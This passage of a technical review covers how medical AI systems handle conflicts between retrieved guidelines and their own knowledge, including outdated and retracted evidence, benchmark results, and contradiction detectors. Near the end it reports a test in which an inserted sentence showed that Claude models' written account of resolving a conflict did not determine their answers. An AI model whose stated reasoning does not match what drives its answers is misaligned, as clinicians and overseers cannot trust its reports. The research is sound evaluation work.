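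A language model then wrote each version into 11 patient scenarios. One was neutral, and each of the others added a social or psychological factor, such as a patient's self-diagnosis. The two versions of 195 recommendations produced 4,290 scenarios, which form the DriftMedQA benchmark. In each scenario, the model under test had to endorse or reject the recommendation.

Wu and colleagues scored the answers in three ways:

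- The endorsement score is the share of the 2,145 scenarios with current advice in which the model endorses it.
- The rejection score is the share of the 2,145 scenarios with outdated advice in which the model rejects it. The average of this and the endorsement score is the overall score.
- The contradiction rate, which the paper calls the internal knowledge conflict ratio, covers the pairs in which the model endorses at least one version. It is the share of those pairs in which the model endorses both, although they exclude each other. A model that endorses at least one version in 90 pairs and both in 45 has a rate of 0.50.

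GPT-4o endorsed 90% of current recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of outdated ones. It therefore accepted about 60% of the outdated recommendations, and must have accepted both versions in at least half the pairs. The gap was wider for Qwen2.5-72B, at 92% and 27.8%. GPT-4o's overall score of 0.65 was still the best of the seven models, while endorsing every recommendation would have scored 0.50.

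These scores partly measure how readily a model agrees. Ministral-8B, a small model, had the best rejection score (0.80) and the lowest contradiction rate (0.34). Its overall score was no higher than the third-placed model's 0.60, so it endorsed at most about 40% of the current advice. It contradicted itself less than the other models because it usually said no, not because its knowledge was more orderly.

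Another weakness of DriftMedQA is that its "outdated" advice was written for the benchmark, so most of it was probably never standard care, and the models had little chance to learn it as such. In a real reversal, the old advice was once standard. Doctors favoured tight control of blood sugar in critically ill patients, for example, until the NICE-SUGAR trial of 2009 found that it increased deaths. A model trained on text from before and after that trial has seen authoritative sources support both positions. DriftMedQA tests whether a model detects an altered recommendation, which is weaker evidence about whether it still relies on outdated advice from its training. Some errors are also less serious than others. In 53 of the pairs, the versions differ in the strength of the recommendation, and accepting both "may consider" and "should recommend" is a much smaller mistake than accepting two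 incompatible treatments.

### Retrieval and preference training as remedies

The first of two remedies Wu and colleagues tried was retrieval. They built a library of the 195 current recommendations and gave the model the two that best matched each scenario. The right recommendation was among those two 92% of the time. The library held no outdated advice, so a model that compared the proposal with the retrieved text should have been able to reject the old version.

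The other remedy was preference training, which changes the model's weights. The researchers used a method called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Each training example contains a piece of advice, a preferred response that endorses the correct version and a dispreferred response that endorses the incorrect one. For each example, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p_new(preferred) / p_old(preferred)) − log(p_new(dispreferred) / p_old(dispreferred)) ] )

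Here p_old is the probability that the original model gives a response, p_new is the probability under the model in training, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling factor. When training starts, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response while halving that of the other, the loss falls to 0.22. The method penalises the old advice as well as rewarding the new, whereas ordinary training on correct answers only rewards the new.

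Retrieval alone raised Llama-3-8B's contradiction rate from 0.45 to 0.70 and Ministral-8B's from 0.34 to 0.40. With retrieval, both models endorsed more of the current advice but rejected less of the outdated advice. Retrieval reduced contradictions in most of the other models. Preference training alone lowered Llama-3-8B's rate to 0.43, and combining it with retrieval lowered the rate to 0.26 for Llama-3-8B and 0.10 for Ministral-8B.

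Wu and colleagues suggest that a retrieved passage can make a model more likely to affirm flawed advice when the detail that makes the advice wrong is subtle. The HbA1c example fits this explanation. The guideline passage differs from the proposal only in its cut-off, 6.5% instead of 7.0%, and a small model may treat the similarity as support for the proposal.

The success of preference training should be heavily discounted, because the researchers trained each model until it could separate all 195 pairs perfectly and the test scenarios used the same pairs. The result shows that a model can apply memorised advice in a new setting, but not that it acquired a general preference for current guidance. The next guideline update would require new pairs and another round of training, whereas an operator can update a library by replacing a document. Preference training also requires access to a model's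 weights, so the researchers could not try it on GPT-4o.

### American advice by default

Conflicts between different countries' actual guidelines are a more realistic test of a model's memory. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 fictitious cases about imaging of the brain and nervous system. In each, a US guideline disagrees with one from France, the UK, Canada or a European society about whether to order a scan, which kind, when, or with what technical settings. Such differences are often related to how hospitals work. For suspected stroke, US protocols favour a CT scan because it quickly rules out bleeding, while French ones emphasise early MRI to find the cause and predict recovery.

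The researchers tested OpenAI's o3 from the US, Mistral Large from France and DeepSeek R1 from China. When the prompt contained only the case, each model gave the US answer in 27 of 30 cases. When they translated the cases into French, the models still gave the US answer in 24 to 26. A US answer was not strictly wrong, since the prompt named no guideline.

In the next test, the prompt named the guideline to use, and two neuroradiologists checked whether the answer followed it. The researchers then repeated the test once with web search switched on and once with the complete guideline attached as a PDF. Each entry in the table is the share of correct answers out of 30.

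| Help given | Guideline named | DeepSeek R1 | o3 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | US | 86.7% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| None | Non-US | 30.0% | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| Web search | US | 80.0% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Web search | Non-US | 50.0% | 80.0% | 63.3% |
| Guideline as PDF | US | 93.3% | 100.0% | 93.3% |
| Guideline as PDF | Non-US | 86.7% | 90.0% | 80.0% |

Bazerbachi and colleagues chose cases in which the guidelines conflict, so the 30% figures don't estimate how well these models know non-US guidelines in general. A model that defaults to US practice will fail almost all of these cases but correctly answer the many questions on which countries agree. These cases are still the ones that matter for studying conflict. The models confidently gave the content of one guideline under the name of another, and a user who had asked for the French recommendation would have had no warning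 that the answer came from a different guideline.

Because the PDF helped so much, the models probably could not recall the non-US text, rather than resisting it. However, the document was not the only difference between the tests, because the researchers ran the unaided ones through the companies' programming interfaces and the others on the public chat websites. Even with the PDF, 17 of 180 answers across the three models were wrong. Mistral Large's overall accuracy was 86.7%, although the paper's abstract reports more than 90% for every model.

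MedGemma 1.5, which Google trained on medical text and images, did no better. Its answers followed the named non-US guideline in one of 30 English cases and the US one in 15. With four billion parameters, it is far smaller than the others, so its size may explain this result more than its training does. All of these models are now old or small, and current ones may cover more non-US guidelines. But Google's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash also found an advantage for US scenarios, which suggests that newer models still have the problem.

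### Guidelines that rest on retracted trials

The neuroradiology study counts an answer as correct if it matches the guideline, but a guideline can be wrong. The simplest reason is that it is out of date. A library that still holds superseded guidance, such as the older US blood pressure thresholds, will supply wrong advice that looks authoritative.

A current guideline can also rest on research that journals have retracted, or formally withdrawn, since its panel met because the data or conduct could not be trusted. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, traced what happens to guidelines after such retractions. Their study, VITALITY, started from 1,330 retracted randomised trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had statistically pooled the results of at least one with those of other trials in a meta-analysis.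 The researchers reproduced 3,902 of these meta-analyses exactly, then recalculated the results without the retracted trials.

Removing the retracted trials changed the direction of the pooled effect in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, its statistical significance in 16.0%, and its size by more than half in 15.7%. Xu and colleagues found 68 reviews with results whose implied conclusion had largely changed, either because both direction and significance had changed or because a significant effect had reversed direction. 157 guideline documents had drawn on those reviews.

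One example concerns droperidol, a drug for nausea after surgery. A 2006 review pooled eight trials to see whether it caused dizziness, but journals have since retracted all eight, leaving no evidence on that question. A 2014 guideline from the Society for Ambulatory Anaesthesia drew on the review and stated that the safety of such drugs "is well established". A system that retrieved this passage would accurately quote a real guideline that drew on trials that have since been retracted.

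The figure of 157 is easy to overinterpret, because a guideline can cite an affected review without using the affected result. For example, the droperidol review also compared the drug with granisetron, another anti-nausea drug. Droperidol looked worse in the combined results of 19 trials, but the difference disappeared when Xu and colleagues kept only the three unretracted trials. The 2014 guideline did not use that comparison. The percentages describe only meta-analyses that contained a retracted trial, so they don't measure what share of all guidelines is unsound. On the other hand, the search missed guidelines that were not in English and those that cited a retracted trial directly.

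Neither a search engine nor a language model can easily detect that a guideline relies on a retracted trial. The retraction notice appears on the trial, while the guideline cites a review that includes the trial. Even specialists miss these notices: 38% of the affected reviews were published after a journal had already retracted one of their trials. The model's own knowledge is not an independent check, because the model may have been trained on the same trials, reviews and guidelines. When its answer agrees with the retrieved guideline, both may contain the same error, and a system that flags only disagreements would miss it.

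### Sound documents that the system misreads or misses

Even with perfect guidelines, a system can answer incorrectly if it retrieves the wrong passage or misuses the right one. OpenEvidence, a search and decision-support tool for clinicians, illustrates this risk. Its makers claim that almost two-thirds of US physicians actively use it.

Jessica Bergsbaken of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and colleagues asked a popular AI clinical tool specific questions about drug treatment, then checked both its advice and its summaries of sources. According to UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026), the tool made dosing errors for a heart drug, including a dangerously high dose. When asked about managing miscarriage, it summarised research that did not apply to the question. *Article of Interest* (2026), a blog post from the librarians' group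 WHSLA, notes that earlier research on such tools had largely overlooked this second kind of error. Readers may struggle to catch it because the cited paper exists and its summary may look reasonable until someone opens the paper. These examples show that both kinds of error happen, but not how often they happen in everyday use.

The best evidence on frequencies comes from *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025). The study used 200 questions, half from real patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The researchers used expert answers to compile 1,924 "must-have statements", the facts that an adequate reply needs. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered every question with and without retrieved documents. Eighteen medical students, residents and fellows then judged whether each statement appeared in the retrieved passages and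 in the answers, and identified which passages the models had cited.

The search was the weakest step. It covered research abstracts, textbooks, Wikipedia and 723,000 passages from clinical guidelines, and returned 16 passages per question. Only 21.8% of those passages contained any of the required facts, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 did. Such search software ranks passages by similarity to the question, but the fact needed to answer a medical question may look nothing like the question. When asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the system retrieved passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama-3.1-8B included some of that material in its answer.

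The models also selected poorly from the retrieved passages. More than half of the passages they cited were irrelevant, and GPT-4o cited just under half of the relevant ones. One of its answers gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used that dose but had not examined its safety.

Retrieval sometimes displaced knowledge the model already had. When the search found no support for must-have statements, Llama-3.1-8B scored 39.4% for covering them, compared with 46.7% when it had no documents at all. The share of GPT-4o's answers that were free of factual errors fell from 68.0% to 62.0% when it received documents. The judges agreed only moderately about what counted as factual, so the exact size of that fall is uncertain, but the documents did not produce the expected improvement.

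### Whether retrieval still helps strong models

Kim and colleagues next tried to improve the search. In the new version, the model first answers the question without documents, and the system searches the library using the reasoning from that answer instead of the original question. A small model, trained on the experts' relevance judgements, then discards passages that seem irrelevant. The main model receives the original question with any remaining passages. If there are none, it answers from its own knowledge.

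The researchers compared both kinds of retrieval with no retrieval on 2,374 questions from five public collections. The table lists the nine models in order of their accuracy without documents and gives the change in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without documents | Change with standard retrieval | Change with improved retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | +2.1 | +6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | +0.7 | +2.6 |
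| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | −0.3 | +3.1 |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | −1.4 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | −0.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | −2.6 | −1.0 |

Standard retrieval lowered the accuracy of six of the nine models. The improved version was more accurate than standard retrieval in every model, but its advantage over no retrieval generally shrank as the models got better, and the two strongest gained nothing. GPT-5.4 still scored one point lower with it than without retrieval, a difference that could be chance. On 1,278 published case puzzles from the JAMA journals, standard retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by five points, from 85.4% to 80.4%, and the improved version recovered four of them.

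Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models already know most of what a general medical library contains, so relevant passages add little while irrelevant ones can still mislead. The choice of questions probably contributes too, because exam questions and published cases test established knowledge, which models recall most reliably. The researchers note that these tests rarely cover recently updated guidelines, a hospital's own protocols or a patient's records, which are the main reasons to use retrieval in medicine.

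The Google study of *BMJ Best Practice* scenarios found the opposite with a newer model. Gemini 3.8 Flash did clearly better with reference texts than without them. The study used a library of a few hundred edited monographs, whereas Kim and colleagues searched tens of millions of passages of very mixed quality. The answer key also came from those monographs, so the right document was guaranteed to help. The two studies are compatible if strong models do better with the right document but worse with many loosely related ones.

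Improved retrieval can make conflicts harder to detect, because the search starts from the model's own reasoning and tends to find support for its first idea. In one child's case, the model initially favoured parvovirus B19 infection. The search was based on that diagnosis and found nothing on the correct one, the tick-borne disease ehrlichiosis. A retrieved passage that agrees with the model is weaker confirmation when the model's initial answer guided the search.

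One part of the study used records of 2,019 real dermatology consultations from hospitals in Connecticut. Privacy rules limited this part to the two Llama models. With improved retrieval, the smaller model's first suggestion matched a diagnosis in the record 10.5 percentage points more often, and the larger model's 5.3 points more often. But in 40 cases that dermatologists reviewed for the smaller model, it missed a severe or urgent diagnosis six times each with no retrieval, standard retrieval and improved retrieval.

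A comparison of commercial products, published by Vishwanath and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, seems to agree with the nine-model table. It tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two tools that draw on clinical sources, against GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the scores. On licensing exam questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. On open-ended health conversations, the general models scored between 77.0% and 88.0%, and the two clinical tools 62.6% and 61.3%. In the final part, described in CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study*, 12 US clinicians judged answers to 100 real clinical queries without knowing which system had produced them, and they also rated the general models higher.

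AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* reports that OpenEvidence publicly accused the researchers behind the comparison of bias and of methodological failings beyond repair. Whether or not that complaint is justified, the study can't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the products differ in much more than their access to documents. A clinical tool may run on a weaker underlying model, or write shorter answers that lose marks in open-ended conversations. Measuring what documents contribute requires testing the same model with and without them, as Kim and colleagues did. The exam result does help explain their table, since a model that already answers 97% of such questions correctly has almost nothing to gain from retrieval.

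### Why average accuracy does not settle a disagreement

These results are average accuracies over all questions, and the guideline and the model agree on most of them. The averages therefore contain very little information about which is right when the two disagree, and they are weak evidence that a strong model should rely on its own knowledge and a weak one on retrieved documents.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's own knowledge gives the right answer to 850 of 1,000 questions and the retrieved guideline gives the right answer to 820. The two disagree on 100 questions, 20 of which concern advice that a medical society revised after the model's training.

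| Disagreements | Number | Guideline right | Model right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice revised after training | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| All others | 80 | 12 | 59 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 60 | 10 |

A developer who saw only the average accuracies, 85% for the model and 82% for the guidelines, would always side with the model and get 850 questions right. The system would then give outdated advice on almost every recently revised topic. Following the guideline on revised topics and the model elsewhere would get 867 right, more than either source alone. The reason for a disagreement is useful in choosing between the sources, and the averages don't include it.

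Averages in published results hide the same detail because gains and losses cancel, as they did in MedMisBench. GPT-5.4's five-point loss on the JAMA cases could mean that, in every 100 answers, the documents made five right answers wrong and corrected none, or that they made 25 wrong and corrected 20. Knowing when to follow the documents would be valuable only in the second case.

The answer key also often determines in advance whether the guideline or the model counts as right. DriftMedQA, the neuroradiology study and the Google study define the correct answer as what the guideline recommends, so a model that departs from the guideline is marked wrong however good its reasons. In tests built on exam questions, the key records what the examiners accepted when they wrote the question, so a model that follows a later guideline could be marked wrong even though its answer is up to date.

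Agreement with a guideline also doesn't guarantee a better result for the patient. Bazerbachi and colleagues acknowledge this and cite preliminary evidence from a study at the Penda Health clinics in Kenya that support from a language model can reduce diagnostic errors even when its advice does not strictly follow local guidelines. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would select only the questions on which the model and the retrieved guideline disagree, and record whether the cause was date, country, patient group or a misreading. Specialists would then judge the two answers without knowing which came from the guideline.

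## Detecting contradictions between texts while a question is being answered

A system must detect that two sources disagree before it can choose between them. Some detectors compare the retrieved texts with one another, and others compare them with the model's knowledge. Both have to work in the short time between a question and its answer, on whatever passages the search returns.

*A corpus of potentially contradictory research claims from cardiovascular research abstracts* defines two texts as contradictory when their claims about the same fact cannot both be true. In medicine, the hard part is often deciding whether two texts are about the same fact.

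### Comparing abstracts sentence by sentence

Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, built a detector for research abstracts from PubMed, a large public database of biomedical papers. It relies on natural language inference (NLI), which means classifying whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Sosa, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Contradictory COVID-19 Drug Efficacy Claims from Biomedical Literature*, had already applied NLI to claims about COVID-19 drugs. The newer detector compares two abstracts in four steps:

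1. It splits each abstract into sentences.
2. A language model called SPECTER converts each sentence into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Sentences on similar subjects get similar lists.
3. The detector pairs every sentence in one abstract with every sentence in the other and keeps the pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. This measure is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.
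4. An NLI classifier trained on medical text gives each remaining pair a probability of support, neutrality and contradiction. The highest contradiction probability becomes the score for the two abstracts.

In symbols, for abstracts a and b:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

C(a, b) = max P_con(s, t), over all sentences s in a and t in b with cos(h(s), h(t)) ≥ 0.75

Here h(s) is the embedding of sentence s, and P_con is the classifier's contradiction probability. Javadi and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.75 because values below 0.70 tended to produce false alarms and values above 0.80 missed subtle contradictions.

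Suppose two abstracts report trials of vitamin D in adults with asthma. With invented sentences and numbers, the comparison might look like this:

| First abstract | Second abstract | Cosine similarity | Contradiction probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin D reduced asthma attacks. | Vitamin D did not reduce asthma attacks. | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Participants took 2,000 units a day. | Participants took 4,000 units a day. | 0.92 | 0.88 |
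| Vitamin D reduced asthma attacks. | Inhaler technique varied between clinics. | 0.58 | Not scored |

The two abstracts score 0.97, and their findings do conflict. But if both trials had found fewer attacks, the abstracts would still have scored 0.88, only because the doses differed. The classifier was trained partly on the MedNLI dataset, which helps explain this kind of error. According to Zhang and colleagues, people created the dataset by writing supporting, contradicting and neutral sentences to go with clinical descriptions. Two different doses contradict each other if both sentences describe the same patient, but not if they describe separate trials.

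Splitting abstracts into sentences can also remove the detail that reconciles their conclusions. Suppose one trial enrolled heart attack survivors and concluded that "aspirin reduced cardiovascular events", while another enrolled healthy people over 70 and concluded that "aspirin did not reduce cardiovascular events". Both conclusions can be true. But if each abstract describes its participants in an earlier sentence, the classifier receives only the conclusions and might give them a contradiction probability of 0.97. A more accurate classifier would make the same mistake without the information about the populations.

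Differences of this kind are common. Lan, Menke and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contradictory Evidence on Drug-Disease Associations at Scale*, collected 542 contradictory pairs of claims from abstracts of randomised trials. The trials used different outcome measures in 64.0% of the pairs, different populations in 51.3%, and different doses or lengths of treatment in 35.6%. *Towards a characterization of apparent contradictions* also found that differences in context, such as species and dosage, accounted for most of the apparent contradictions it examined.

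Lan and colleagues' system, DrugCon, uses a language model to extract each trial's conclusion, match conclusions about the same drug and disease, look for contradictions, and suggest which features of the studies explain them. Its F1 score for finding contradictions was 0.744, higher than those of the NLI systems they compared it with. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of true contradictions it flags. A system needs the explanation for a contradiction to tell a real dispute from a difference in patients, but DrugCon's F1 for identifying the explanation was only 0.482.

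Systems score much higher when someone has already picked out the sentences to compare. In *2024 MCBK North American chapter meeting*, Kahanda reported an F1 of 97% for a medical language model on ready-made pairs of cardiovascular claims. DrugCon had to find and match the claims before comparing them, which is closer to what a system does when answering a live question.

### Whether contradictory abstracts make answers worse

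Javadi and colleagues used their detector to test how contradictions affect a model's answers. They took consumer leaflets for 1,476 medicines from the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), Australia's medicines regulator, and turned six standard headings into questions such as "Why am I using abacavir?", for a total of 8,856 questions. PubMed searches found abstracts for 1,074 of the medicines, with about 14 for each question that had any. Five open models, from 270 million to 47 billion parameters, answered from the abstracts, and the researchers compared the answers with the leaflets.

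Each model answered under three conditions. It received the abstracts ranked most similar to the question, those with the highest average contradiction score against the rest of the pool, or those with the lowest. The table gives ROUGE-1, which measures how many individual words an answer shares with the leaflet.

| Model | Most similar | Least contradictory | Most contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
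| Falcon3-7B | 0.154 | 0.151 | 0.148 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.060 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.114 | 0.100 | 0.098 |
| Med-LLaMA3-8B | 0.156 | 0.137 | 0.134 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.163 | 0.140 | 0.131 |
| Average | 0.1306 | 0.1184 | 0.1142 |

Javadi and colleagues state that contradictory documents lowered ROUGE-1 by 18.2% on average, but their figures show a fall from 0.1306 to 0.1142, which is 12.6%. Averaging the five models' percentage falls instead gives 12.2%, so the method of averaging does not explain the difference. Only Mixtral's score fell by more than 18.2%.

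About three quarters of the fall also occurs with the least contradictory abstracts, so contradiction probably explains only a small part of it. The researchers chose the "most similar" abstracts using a formula that rewards relevance to the question and recent publication, but chose the other two sets by contradiction score alone. Those two sets therefore differ from the first in relevance and age as well as in how much their documents conflict.

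A fairer comparison is between the least and most contradictory sets, where the fall is 3.5%. Even this could understate the harm. An abstract on an unrelated subject has few sentences similar enough to compare, so it will tend to get a low contradiction score. The least contradictory set may therefore contain the least relevant documents, which would lower its ROUGE-1 as well.

Word overlap also can't show whether an answer is medically correct. Suppose the leaflet reads "Do not take this medicine with alcohol". The dangerous answer "Take this medicine with alcohol" shares five of the leaflet's seven words and gets a ROUGE-1 F1 score of 0.83. The correct answer "Avoid drinking while you are on these tablets" shares none and scores zero. The prompt also told models to reply that the evidence was insufficient when the abstracts did not support an answer. A model that rightly gave this reply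 would score almost zero, and contradictory abstracts may well lead to that reply more often.

Javadi and colleagues also compared embeddings of the answers and leaflets, which depend less on exact wording. By this measure, the score was 5.2% lower for the most contradictory set than for the most similar one, though they report 8.3%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that contradictions harm answers, and the benchmarks that put a known falsehood beside a known truth are much stronger.

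### How false alarms multiply

Javadi and colleagues do not report checking the detector's flags against human judgement, and the scores suggest that many of the flags are false alarms. Of the 28,389 documents in their analysis, 29% had an average contradiction score of at least 0.8 against the other abstracts retrieved for the same question. It is unlikely that almost a third of abstracts contradict most of the other papers on their subject, even in a field as contentious as medical research.

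Taking the highest probability likely inflates the scores. If 20 sentence pairs pass the similarity filter and the classifier wrongly flags 2% of consistent pairs, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, assuming independent errors. Longer abstracts contain more sentences, so they have more chances of a false flag. Javadi and colleagues found higher scores in papers published since the early 2000s and concluded that contradictions had become more common, but longer abstracts could produce the same trend.

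The problem grows again when a search returns several documents. If n documents all agree, they form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If the detector wrongly flags a share f of consistent pairs and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^(n(n − 1)/2)

The table shows the result when f is 5%.

| Documents retrieved | Pairs to compare | Chance of at least one false alarm |
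|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 10 | 40% |
| 10 | 45 | 90% |
| 20 | 190 | More than 99.9% |

A detector that is right about 95% of consistent pairs would therefore raise a false alarm on two out of five questions when each question has five documents. Cutting that to one question in 20 would require an error rate of about 0.5% per pair. In practice, errors are not independent. The detector may wrongly flag one oddly worded abstract as contradicting several others, so false alarms would be concentrated in fewer questions than the table implies.

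Requiring two classifiers to agree can reduce false alarms. In a check on generated hospital discharge notes, *BioMamba* counted a contradiction only if two NLI models each gave it a probability above 0.7. If each model independently flagged 5% of consistent pairs by mistake, both would flag only 0.25%, and the risk of a false alarm among five documents would fall from 40% to about 2.5%. The real gain would be smaller, because models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. Requiring agreement also misses more real conflicts. Two independent models that each find 80% of contradictions would both find only 64%.

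### Giving all the documents to a language model

NLI compares two texts at a time, but some conflicts involve three. Suppose one guideline suggests ibuprofen for a patient's joint pain, another recommends lithium for the same patient's bipolar disorder, and a drug label warns that ibuprofen can raise lithium to toxic levels. No two of these documents contradict each other, but together they rule out following both guidelines without precautions.

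Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, call this a conditional contradiction. They tested whether a language model could find such conflicts by reading all the retrieved documents at once. For 20 documents, this avoids 190 pairwise comparisons. Their 1,867 document sets covered general topics, and about three in eight contained no planted contradiction. The best detector was Claude 3 Sonnet instructed to think step by step. Of its flags, 95.1% were correct, but it found only 56.6% of the contradictions. The same instruction lowered the share that Llama-3.3-70B found from 53.5% to 19.8%. Conflicts between two documents were the easiest for the models to detect, and those within a single document were generally the hardest. Human annotators recognised only 17 of 40 conditional contradictions.

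These models are old, but later ones have also missed many conflicts. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* tested models on full research papers about microbes and cancer. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 were the only models to find any of the 13 contradictions that a human evaluator had identified, and they found just one. GPT-5 also found five that the evaluator had missed. In tests by Xie and Du, GPT-5 and two other models found only 8% to 18% of guideline conflicts. Xie and Du use a logic solver instead.

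Pairwise NLI is therefore likely to flag too many contradictions, while the language models that read the whole set flagged too few. *ConflictRAG* (2026) combines a cheap classifier with a language model that reviews only selected cases, and reports 90.8% accuracy at 62% lower cost. A system can also detect some contradictions before anyone asks a question. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, 2026), a language model compares each new passage with similar ones already in the library, and the user resolves any conflict before the passage is added. In a test on documents with contradictory revisions, this cut the share of affected questions with contaminated context from 85% to 18%. The method still requires someone who knows which revision is right.

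### Answering with and without the documents

None of these methods can find a conflict between the documents and the model's own knowledge, because that knowledge is not written down. The simplest way to reveal it is to ask the model the question once without the documents and once with them. The system flags the question if the answers differ. It can compare multiple-choice answers directly, but it needs NLI or another model to judge whether two free-text answers mean the same thing.

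Suppose the retrieved guideline starts blood pressure treatment at 130. The comparison could turn out in any of these ways:

| Answer without documents | Answer with documents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 130 | Flags a real conflict |
| 140 | 140 | Misses a real conflict, because the model ignored the guideline |
| 130 | 130 | Correctly raises no flag |
| 130 | 140 | Flags a conflict, but the model misread the guideline or its answer varied by chance |

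The weakness in the second row is the most serious. The method detects whether the documents changed the answer, so it misses every conflict in which the model keeps to what it learned. The HealthContradict tests showed that this happens often. A system can catch these conflicts by comparing the model's unaided answer directly with the guideline passage. Neither version detects an error that the model and the guideline share, such as one based on the same retracted trial.

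A single unaided answer is also poor evidence of what the model has learned, because the model may be guessing. In that case, the document fills a gap in the model's knowledge rather than contradicting it. *Task Matters* (2025) counts an answer as the model's belief only if the model gives it under every wording of the question and rejects the alternatives. This stricter test reduces false alarms, but it requires several more calls to the model and excludes weaker beliefs that could still affect an answer. *From Conflict to Consensus* (2026) instead uses disagreement among repeated answers as a signal to search for more evidence.

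A model given documents may still answer from memory. Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, point out that a model may have seen a trial's title, abstract or registration number in training. To distinguish answers based on the text from answers based on recall, they removed the text of cancer trial abstracts step by step and replaced the reported results with contrary ones. A live system could not answer a patient's question from altered results, but developers could use the same technique to test a model in advance.

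### Asking the model to set out the conflict

A single prompt can also elicit both answers. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, tested a five-step version. The model states the answer the retrieved text implies, states the answer from its own knowledge, compares the two, identifies the claim that causes any conflict and checks it against established facts, and gives a final answer.

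The researchers took 500 questions about common misconceptions, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and supplied the misconception as the retrieved text. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 15.0% correctly with a standard prompt and 62.0% with the five steps.

A larger test of general-knowledge questions revealed the cost. The accuracy figures are again for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Retrieved text | Standard prompt | Five-step prompt |
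|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.9% | 67.2% |
| Altered to mislead | 63.0% | 78.1% |

The five steps raised accuracy by 15 points when the text was misleading but lowered it by almost 18 when the text was sound. At these rates, they would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of retrieved texts were misleading, which should not happen in a carefully maintained guideline library. Simply telling the model to use the text but override it when it conflicted with established facts achieved much of the same benefit, raising accuracy on the altered texts to 73.5%.

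Chen and colleagues tried using the five steps only when there seemed to be a conflict, which they detected by having Gemini score how strongly the text contradicted the model's own answer. With this check, 30% of the altered examples went through the five steps, and accuracy was 68.5%. Choosing 30% at random would have given about 67.5%, so the check did little to find the cases in which the extra steps helped.

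They then tested whether the written steps controlled the final answer by inserting the sentence "I will trust the context completely, no conflict exists" into the model's reasoning. Gemini's accuracy on the altered texts fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. The accuracy of three Claude models hardly changed, although the five steps had improved it too. A clinician therefore could not assume that a Claude model's account of how it had resolved a conflict had determined its answer. The test is imperfect because the inserted sentence contains an instruction as well as a false statement, and Gemini may simply have obeyed the instruction.

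The study used only prompts and written answers, so it doesn't examine what happens inside a model, despite the question in its title. The model also produced its "own" answer after receiving the retrieved text, which may have influenced that answer. Asking for it in a separate call without the documents would avoid this problem.

### Signals inside the model

If researchers have access to a model's weights, they can look for a conflict in its internal calculations. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every word or part of a word. Researchers can record these numbers for texts that agree with the model's knowledge and texts that contradict it, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. The simplest probe computes:

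P(conflict) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1.

Such signals exist, at least in small models. *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment on LLaMA-3-8B with 9,492 examples, half of which contained a conflict. A probe on the 13th of the model's 32 layers correctly identified whether an example contained a conflict about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The paper also found that this signal could not fully account for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up, so a conflict probe cannot replace a general check for errors.

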